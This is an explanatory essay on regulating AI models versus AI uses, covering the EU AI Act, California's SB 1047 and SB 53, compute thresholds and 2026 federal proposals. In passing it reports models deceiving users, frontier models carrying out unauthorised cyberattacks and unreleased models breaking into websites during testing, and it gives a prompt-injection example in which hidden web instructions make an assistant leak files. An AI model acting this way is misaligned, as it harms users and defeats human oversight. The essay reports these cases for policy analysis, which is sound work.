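# Regulating AI models versus regulating AI applications and uses

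## Models, systems and deployers: where a legal duty can attach

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide who carries the legal duties. Most current AI products run on a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, images or other data. A law can put duties on the company that trains the model, or on the businesses that use it for a particular purpose, such as hiring or lending. For most of the 2010s the choice hardly mattered, because an AI product usually did one job, so a rule about the product was also a rule about its use. The choice matters more now because general-purpose models can do many tasks and go into many products.

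Lawmakers have since taken different approaches. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note on the law's timetable, describes the European Union's AI Act as regulating both AI systems, according to their risks, and general-purpose models, according to their capabilities. California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places duties on the developers of the most capable models but not on their customers.

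### A hiring tool and the people behind it

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. A start-up fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on old job applications and sells the result as a tool that ranks applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview. A stranger downloads the same weights and uses them to write fraudulent messages.

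The developer knows most about the model itself, including its training data, the amount of computation used to train it and its test results. It can retrain the model, hold back the release, or keep the weights private and offer access only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of that control and knows little about what happens to the model afterwards. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can build a base model without knowing how or why others will fine-tune it, and that others can fine-tune it without knowing how it was built.

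The start-up acts at the next stage, integration. It knows what the tool is for, it chose the job applications, and it can test whether the rankings put women or older applicants at a disadvantage. But it can't see how the base model was originally trained. If the model picked up a bias there, the start-up may notice biased rankings without finding the cause. To narrow this gap, EU law requires many developers to hand over documentation. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications and the origin of its training data.

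Only the employer sees the tool at work. It knows the vacancy, the applicants, how far its recruiters trust the ranking, and who got the job. It can have a person review every rejection or stop using the tool, but it has no practical way to inspect or repair the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that users will generally have little ability to detect dangerous properties built in during training. Their argument concerns deception by very capable models, but a personnel department is no better equipped to trace a bias through billions of weights.

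That leaves the stranger, who has complete control over a copy that nobody can recall. A rule about hiring software would not cover the stranger's fraud, and fraud is already a crime, so a new rule about the use would add little. To make this fraud harder in advance, the law has to apply to the developer before release.

The AI Act names these roles. Under the definition used in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. So a firm that has a contractor train a model and sells it under its own brand is the provider. In the hiring case, the developer is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of an AI system. The employer is the deployer, the organisation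 that uses the system in its own work. One company can hold several roles at once, as a developer does when it runs its own chatbot.

### Where the model stops

All this assumes that a model can be distinguished from a system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. That settles the easy cases, but existing definitions are surprisingly little help with the rest. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms, against 43 of "AI model", and many of the model definitions merely described a model as part of a system.

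Their own definition is narrow. A model consists of trained parameters (the weights) together with the architecture, which specifies how those parameters combine to turn inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects to them. To place a doubtful part, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. A part belongs to the model only if both answers are yes. Applied to the hiring tool, the test of Sun and colleagues gives these results:

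| Part of the hiring tool | Who sets it | Inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Developer | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter: a small set of extra weights trained on job applications | Start-up | Yes |
| System prompt: standing instructions that accompany every request | Start-up | No |
| Database of job descriptions that the tool consults | Start-up or employer | No |
| Filter that deletes dates of birth by a fixed rule | Start-up | No |
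| Filter that has learned from examples to catch abusive text | Start-up | In some cases |

Two filters that do the same job can fall on opposite sides of the line between model and system, depending on whether an engineer wrote the rule or a training process produced it. Yet later in the paper, Sun and colleagues class output filters and guardrails as parts of the system, without making an exception for trained ones. If specialists trying to define the boundary are inconsistent about this, courts probably will be too.

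System prompts contain no trained parameters, so they fall outside the model, but a page of instructions can change a product's behaviour a great deal. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the capacity for sexual content lay in the model and that their app merely exposed it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court found evidence of intent in the system prompts the two had modified, the way they had configured the safety constraints, and the design of the conversations. Nobody had altered the model, so a rule that covered only changes to the weights would not have applied to any of the conduct the court relied on.

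Commercial packaging makes it even harder to separate models from systems. Developers often sell a model already wrapped in filters and prompts and call the whole bundle a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product. Sun and colleagues would hold anyone who supplies a bundle containing a model to the duties of a model provider. But the contents of the bundle matter for the stranger in the example, because a filter on the developer's own servers is not included with downloaded weights. A developer could therefore meet a safety duty with a good filter and still do nothing about the fraud.

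Statutes do not always distinguish models from systems as engineers do. California's SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the OECD's definition of an AI *system*, which the EU has largely adopted. A lawyer could argue from the Californian text that filters and prompts belong to the model, though that argument would be harder to make under EU law.

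### What triggers a duty, and what the duty requires

An AI law has a trigger, which determines who is covered, and a duty, which is what they must then do. People who argue about "regulating models" or "regulating uses" often conflate the two, but Ball and Ramakrishnan distinguish them. The trigger may be a fact about a model (how much computation its training took), a use (the tool ranks job applicants) or a company (it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research). The duty may also concern a model, a use or a company, and not necessarily the same one as the trigger.

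SB 53 shows the mismatch. A developer comes under the statute by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is a model trigger. A second test then sorts developers by size, and those with annual revenue above $500 million, affiliates included, carry the heavier duties. Some of these follow the model, since each new release needs a public report. Many do not. Under the terms set by the State of California, a large developer must:

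- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- describe in that framework its internal governance, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, and its handling of risks from using its own models in-house;
- send summaries of its assessments of those in-house risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule;
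- give staff who work on safety incidents an anonymous channel for warnings, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

These rules govern how a company behaves, but a property of a single model triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan had written a few months earlier that this combination could be a sensible intermediate step, though they would prefer a trigger based on the company itself.

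A law triggered by how AI is used can also place duties on developers. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have covered AI that made decisions with a material effect on people's access to jobs, loans, health care and similar goods. It would have required developers, distributors and the businesses making the decisions to write risk management plans and impact assessments. In the hiring example, a "use-based" law like the Texas bill could therefore apply to the developer, while California's "model-based" law places no duties on the employer, however the employer treats applicants.

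### Counting the operations

The 10^26 trigger in SB 53 is a compute threshold. It counts the total arithmetic operations used to train a model, not operations per second. Regulators like the measure because developers can estimate it in advance and because more computation has broadly produced more capable models. But the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

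For an ordinary large language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the estimate needs only two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Software cuts text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen as the model reads the token, and about four more are needed to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

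Say the developer's model has 200 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Then:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

This is above 10^25, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It is less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would therefore have additional duties under the AI Act, but this model would not trigger any under SB 53. To cross the Californian threshold with the same training data, the developer would need a model of about 1.1 trillion parameters.

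The start-up's fine-tuning of the whole model on 50 million tokens of job applications takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, one part in 300,000 of the original training computation. The European Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses at least about a third of the original computation, so the start-up is far below the threshold.

A developer can also estimate computation from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 operations. This is the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting the threshold creates only a presumption,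 so a model that used ten times as much computation but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

Deciding what to include in the total takes some judgement. For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate private artificial training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, but the model discussed above would exceed the European threshold even with an error that large. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Whether such thresholds still identify the right models is disputed. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported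 in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months.

### Four positions

Supporters of model-level rules would put the main duties on the developers of the most capable models, because dangerous abilities arise in training and only the developer can act before release. Supporters of use-level rules, including Wang and colleagues, would base duties on the purpose and effects of each use, because a general-purpose model's technical properties are a poor guide to the harm it may do in hiring, lending or legal work. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few large companies that develop the most advanced AI, because rules about individual models would miss some of the worst organisational failures, such as stolen secrets or insider sabotage. EU law covers both models and the systems built on them. A model's provider is responsible for the model, while the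 providers and deployers of systems are responsible for what they build and how they use it.

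## The case for duties on developers of frontier models

In the hiring example, only a duty on the developer could have made the stranger's fraud harder in advance. Supporters of such duties apply the same reasoning to far worse crimes and to accidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives an early, detailed version of this argument. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper covers general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon.

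The argument depends on five claims: dangerous abilities form during training; the developer is best placed to find and change them; fixing the model once protects every user; the developers are few and rich; and some harms are too large to rely on punishment afterwards. All five can be disputed, but some are stronger than others.

### What training puts into a model

Training a language model starts mostly with predicting the next token across a large body of text and code, and it produces abilities the developer did not choose. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. A dangerous ability can appear without warning, and the developer may not notice it until the model is already on sale. They also wrote that it was unclear whether models would develop tendencies such as deceiving users, but that it would be rash to dismiss the possibility. If the danger is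 already in the model's weights, a rule that first applies when a bank or hospital installs the model takes effect late.

But some of the danger arises after training, when other people connect a model to new tools. Anderljung and colleagues describe a research group that connected a language model to the internet, hardware manuals, a tool for running code and a remotely controlled laboratory. The group reported that in some cases the model would plan and carry out workable methods of making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. In another experiment, researchers told a narrow drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. A law on frontier models would not cover that program, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave such tools to more targeted laws. For general-purpose models, they want developers to repeat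 their risk assessments whenever someone finds a new way to enhance a released model, which would make developers answerable for risks they only partly control.

Before release, the developer is nearly the only party that can test a model for dangerous abilities and remove them, because nobody else has the model unless the developer grants access. After release, outside researchers can run many of the same tests, and anyone with enough hardware can retrain an open-weight model, so supporters overstate the case when they say, as they often do, that only the developer can do this work. Deployers are still poor substitutes for the developer. A shop that installs a customer-service assistant has no reason to check whether the model can help design a pathogen, and could not retrain it to remove that ability.

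It is less clear whether developers test well and act on what they find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and finds "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. This is a good reason to distrust developers' promises, and it supports an outside check on their work, but it is no reason to move the duty to someone who knows less.

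### One repair or ten thousand

Lawyers have long argued that responsibility for accidents should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply, a party legal scholars call the "cheapest cost avoider". Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). When a general-purpose model is faulty, the cheapest cost avoider will often be its developer.

Suppose a model follows instructions hidden in web pages, so a malicious page can make an assistant leak its user's files. Ten thousand businesses have built products on the model. The developer can retrain and retest the model for $5 million, while each business can build and test its own protection for $4,000. All these figures are invented.

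one repair by the developer = $5 million

10,000 repairs by deployers = 10,000 × $4,000 = $40 million

The developer's repair saves $35 million, and it would be cheaper with any more than 1,250 deployers. It also leaves fewer products unprotected. If each of the 10,000 deployers independently had a 99.9% chance of installing its protection correctly, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 1 in 22,000. A failure matters little if it exposes only one firm's customers, but someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only one unprotected product.

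Relying on one repair is risky because all 10,000 products fail if the retraining does not work. A repair also does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues treat this as a reason to act before release, since models can spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards.

The bigger difficulty is that the right fix may depend on the setting. Suppose the same model, used by the same 10,000 deployers, explains how much of a common painkiller is fatal. Eight thousand of them run homework helpers, shopping assistants and companion apps, and want those answers blocked. The other 2,000 serve hospitals, pharmacies and poison-control lines, and need the answers. If the developer trains the model not to give them, each of the 2,000 loses a product feature worth $30,000.

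developer removes the answers = $5 million + (2,000 × $30,000) = $65 million

8,000 deployers each add a filter = 8,000 × $4,000 = $32 million

In this case, the deployers can solve the problem for half the cost. At these prices, it becomes cheaper to leave the problem to deployers once about 1,030 of them, roughly one in ten, need the behaviour that the others want to block.

A third arrangement may be cheaper than either. The developer could block the answers by default and let verified medical customers switch them on. If building the switch cost $8 million and each verification cost $500, the total would be $9 million. The developer would be responsible for building the switch, and the hospital for how it used the switch. This works only while the developer hosts the model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the block.

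The least-cost argument is therefore strong for behaviour that almost nobody legitimately needs, such as giving instructions for making nerve agents, and weak for most questions in medicine, hiring or law. Computer security is hard to classify. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model that finds software vulnerabilities could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders can use it to find and patch the flaws first. A developer that removed this ability would also take it away from defenders.

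### Few developers, very large harms

A regulator can supervise a few companies more closely than 10,000 businesses. ARI's August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, relies on this. The law would cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year, so the companies it covers could afford a testing team.

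ARI expects the number of covered developers to grow, and concedes that more efficient methods may eventually let models trained with less computation match today's frontier. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's lower threshold, which suggests how fast such numbers can rise. If that happens, a regulator would have to either raise the threshold and risk missing dangerous models, or keep it and supervise many more companies. Large developers may also welcome heavy duties that smaller rivals cannot afford. A spending threshold spares most start-ups, but not a company just large enough to cross it.

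The supporters' fifth claim is that when the possible harm is this large, the law should act before a model is released. Criminal law and lawsuits mostly work after the damage, and damages cannot reverse an epidemic. The threat of them is supposed to make people careful, but Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this threat can be too weak, because a company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. A developer worth $20 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of that sum.

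Critics can reply that the costs of testing and delay are certain while the disasters are speculative. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities of the kind they feared, but that assessment is out of date. Frontier models have since carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, as the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) recounts. ARI also cites evidence that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds inside a company before any release, though neither fact shows how likely a catastrophe is.

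Bommasani and colleagues argue that lawmakers should not wait for a major harm before acting. They would count past harms, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies as evidence. They also warn that early choices, such as the design of the internet, are hard to undo. This is a fair answer to the complaint that there is no evidence, but it does not settle how much a country should spend on precautions, which remains the weakest point in the case for heavy duties.

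### SB 1047

California's legislature turned these ideas into a bill in 2024. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computation. ARI's later blueprint uses the same two numbers, but applies the $100 million threshold to a company's yearly spending on all its training rather than to the cost of a single model.

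The duties ran through the life of the model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, write a safety and security plan, and have the means to shut the model down.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
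- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year, and it had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public textbook.

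The "reasonable care" standard comes from negligence law. A court would ask whether the developer had taken the precautions that a careful developer would take, so a developer would not be at fault merely because its model played a part in a disaster. The shutdown duty covered only the training run and the copies under the developer's control, not copies that others had downloaded.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model with $200 million of training computation, the first penalty would have been at most $20 million, which is small compared with a $500 million harm, though the attorney general could also seek damages. The bill therefore relied more on the duties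 it imposed before release than on the fear of fines.

The bill's sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed a joint letter of support with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The letter called the bill light-touch for the size of the risks. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company that the bill could have covered, said that California should probably pass it because governments regulate other products that may endanger the public. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also backed it, writing that their companies could feasibly test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. Their statement is useful support for the claim that developers can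 carry the duty, because it comes from people who did the work. Anthropic was more cautious, telling the governor after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

### From a published plan to an adequate one

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked three academic and policy leaders to advise on guardrails for generative AI. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", and its main recommendations were about information: developers should publish more about their data, security and testing, the law should protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and somebody should collect reports of harm after release.

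SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, retreated from SB 1047 in one important respect by relying on a duty to publish a safety plan. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had listed duties that governments could place on frontier developers, including assessing risks and putting safety and security measures in place. A duty to publish is weaker than either, because a developer can satisfy it by describing poor precautions accurately. SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its plan, but the developer still writes it.

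The 2026 proposals for a federal law start from that gap. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each published a blueprint for federal legislation on frontier AI, so the leading developers were no longer arguing against having such a law. But ARI complained that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Its own blueprint would have a regulator set minimum standards for every developer's plan in five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. The regulator could change the technical details as safety research advanced, but could not lower the margin of safety.

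Examiners would then check whether each developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. A developer that promised one afternoon of testing for biological risks, and carried it out, would pass the first check and fail the second. ARI would let accredited private firms take over part of the first check once enough competent ones exist, but the government would always decide whether a plan is good enough. A permanent team would inspect each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks.

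The blueprint also covers models that a developer uses only internally, and requires confidential reports every three months on how far the company has automated its own research. In an emergency, named senior officials could order an immediate halt to training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent.

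ARI wants such limits partly because the government has already been stopping releases without them. ARI says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. It calls this a de facto licensing scheme and says the administration has not specified its criteria. That gives developers some reason to prefer written rules, even strict ones. Anderljung and colleagues had raised licensing in 2023 as one option among several, with a warning about overregulation.

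### The Senate draft of September 2026

The strongest current proposal for such duties is a bill that three US senators were negotiating in September 2026: John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks. They had published no text by mid-September, so most of what is known about the bill's terms comes from Senate aides and lobbyists.

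*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a proposed Senate bill would give developers a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the products. Negotiators were also discussing whether to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, which a company could challenge in federal court. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities and would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

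SB 1047 had used a similar standard of care, but it let the developer judge whether a model was safe to release, and the attorney general could sue if the developer broke the rules. Under the Senate draft, officials could ask for the evidence, run their own tests and stop the release. How much the draft would require of developers depends on what "reasonable" means, and Rozen could not establish what would qualify.

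The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. ARI accepts a narrow override of this kind, but only in exchange for strong federal duties. If the senators weakened the duty of care and kept the override, developers could have lighter obligations than state law already imposes.

The talks soon ran into a dispute over how far the bill should go, as Gold (2026) described in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, although the bill was still the most likely route to a law that year. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar had told them the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would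 have to come in the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

The Democrats then won control of the next Congress. By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set limits on AI quickly once the new Congress meets, and one senator had proposed a special committee to work on this, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026). President Donald Trump had said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new rules. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

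## The case for regulating uses instead of models

Supporters of regulating uses think a law about models is a poor place to start, but they disagree about what to do instead. Trump's view that existing powers are enough would require the least new legislation. Prosecutors and agencies would enforce the laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against anyone who breaks them with AI, and legislatures would add little or nothing. Other supporters want new rules for sensitive uses, such as medical care or criminal justice. Others would put most of the effort into defences outside the model, such as better email scanners or checks on people who order biological materials. Arguments for these defences don't show that new laws are unnecessary.

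### Why a model cannot recognise a phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made the best-known argument for this position in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the text is that of an ordinary email, about an urgent deadline for example. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the sender doesn't need to show the model, so a model could avoid ever writing a phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

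They argue that other misuses also depend on context the model lacks. An essay question reads the same whether or not it is homework. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about synthetic biology, so preventing a model from ever helping would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions.

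Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and memorised copyrighted text is also a problem however it is used. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because the public would lose much less than if all emails were blocked. Part of their argument, then, is that a block inside the model makes sense where few people lose anything by it, which is also where the case for putting the duty on developers was strongest.

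For everything else, they would put most defences where the attacks arrive, using email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses against phishing, and detection of fake accounts against disinformation. A company that hosts a model can also review whole accounts, which is easier than judging each request separately. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and that 15% of a fraudster's emails press the reader to click a link immediately, compared with 5% of an honest marketer's.

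odds of fraud after one such email = (1/999) × 3 = 1 to 333

odds of fraud after 200 emails, 30 of them of this kind = (1/999) × 3^30 × (0.85/0.95)^170 ≈ 1,265 to 1

One pushy email is almost worthless as evidence, but two hundred emails would justify closing the account. (The sum treats each email as independent evidence, and a fraudster who spreads the work over many accounts would be harder to catch.)

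Narayanan and Kapoor's essay does not fully support those who cite it against duties on developers. They want the law to require whoever hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and the host is often the developer. They also think developers should bear some of the costs of misuse, though they know of no legal tool that would make them do so.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they never called work on models useless. They and O'Keefe differ mainly over how often safety measures belong in the model.

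A more damaging reply is that somebody can supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the wording of a request often cannot settle whether to answer it, and that a user can invent an innocent background. It proposes checking the user through identity documents, membership of an institution or a government certificate, for example. Such checks would help more with biology than with email, because few people need advanced laboratory methods and nearly everyone writes emails. Developers can also avoid having to judge whether to answer a request by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that such filtering builds safeguards that resist tampering. Developers can therefore make a model much less useful to a terrorist without making it refuse all bioengineering requests.

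The argument also applies better to models that give text to a person than to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that runs a whole phishing operation builds the fake web page as well as the email, so it has the information that the email-writing model lacked. A careful criminal could still split the job between several agents. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said that their argument applied less strongly to accidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that unreleased models broke into websites in 2026 while their developers were testing them. Better email scanners would do little to prevent accidents of this kind.

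### Rules that are broad but shallow

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators can use one law to cover tools that rank job applicants, score borrowers and screen tenants, because all of them help somebody make a decision about a person. That law can set rules on notice, explanation and discrimination. A general-purpose model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce code. These other uses raise worries about unsuitable content, invented legal citations and security holes, which have little in common with each other or with hiring.

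The features these uses do share are technical, such as the model's size and the computation used to build it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on such features end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A compute threshold can miss a program that needs little computation but spreads misinformation, and catch a large climate model that poses no threat. It also gives companies a reason to reach the same result by another technical route. Wang and colleagues compare this with EU rules on crops altered by recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be no safer.

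Their other main objection is that base models are harder to test than applications. The start-up in the hiring example can hold back some old applications, run its tool on them and compare the rankings with what actually happened. This test has a clear target, uses the kind of input the tool will receive, and can be repeated by another tester. The base model's developer has no such task to test, so it relies on general benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions. The scores may be a poor guide to how the model will rank job applicants after the start-up has changed it. Wang and colleagues criticize SB 1047, for example, because it would have made developers assess possible harm before anyone knew how customers would use the model.

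This argument is convincing for hiring, but less so for the disasters that SB 1047 aimed to prevent. Whether a model can give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent is a fairly definite question, and testers can investigate it without knowing where the model will be used. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is safe, because new tools may bring out further abilities later, but failing it is a reason to hold the model back whatever its customers intend. The criticism that model rules are shallow also applies more to their triggers than to the duties they impose, which can be quite specific even when a crude compute threshold decides who must follow them.

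Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Regulators should normally aim at what AI does and the harm that results, whatever technology is behind it.
- They should use technical measures such as compute thresholds only as a last resort. Rules on uses must be impractical for the risk in question; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the technical rule must outweigh its harms.
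- They should look at the whole "risk chain", the series of steps from a harmful intention to actual harm, and strengthen the obstacles along it.

Wang and colleagues name catastrophic harm as a reason for technical rules that apply in advance, and they discuss engineered pandemics as a possible case. They also write that upstream providers should not escape responsibility for downstream harm. Someone could accept the whole paper and still support duties on frontier developers, provided the duties covered only a few extreme risks and the government kept revising the criteria that trigger them.

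The risk chain is the more original proposal. To make a biological weapon, a person has to turn an idea into genetic data, turn the data into a living organism, grow and test it, and spread it. Each step needs materials, equipment or skill. A regulator would list these obstacles, identify which existing safety rules depend on them, and ask whether AI weakens any of the obstacles, for instance by merging steps or finding a route that avoids controlled ingredients. If physical materials remain hard to get, the government can screen orders for them and license the laboratories without making any rules about models.

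Such controls would also stop a terrorist who doesn't use AI, which is a strong point in their favour. They work less well when an attack has no physical step. An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory or delivery of materials, so the defender has to rely on patched software and quick detection, which are often missing.

### Start-ups and the law already in force

The commercial case is mostly about competition. Perault (2025) wrote *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* for a16z, a venture capital firm that makes money when the technology companies in its funds grow, so it has an obvious interest in light rules for developers. Perault argues that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to new rules and a start-up cannot, so rules on training models would leave consumers with fewer products to choose from. He adds that such rules do not directly protect anyone.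 Fraud is a crime with or without AI, he argues, and the law punishes an attack with a hammer without regulating how people make hammers.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning online, uses the example of fake product reviews in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*. A model cannot distinguish a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot control how either uses it. Ng therefore praised a federal ban on fake reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would impose civil penalties for making and distributing nonconsensual deepfake pornography. Jeremy Howard, who also teaches machine learning, argues in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for misuse, only big companies with good lawyers will create them. He would regulate high-risk uses in health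 care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

Perault, Ng and Howard want different laws. Ng's two examples are both new rules, and Howard wants new rules for whole sectors. Perault would mainly enforce existing laws, and accepts that this may take money, for example to train prosecutors and help agencies share information. Perault would add laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, including harm to competition.

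The competition argument depends on where the threshold lies. SB 1047's cost threshold left out nearly every start-up, although a start-up that builds on someone else's model could still suffer if that model became more expensive or disappeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz checked share prices for signs of economic damage. When the bill's chances on a betting market fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September 2024, he saw no substantial movement in the shares of the big AI companies. Prices also moved little on the first trading day after the veto. This evidence is weak, because other news affected chip companies that day and start-ups have no listed shares, but it does not suggest that investors expected the bill to cripple the industry.

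### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

Perault is right that consumer protection law has no exception for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, has begun to test how far it applies to AI developers.

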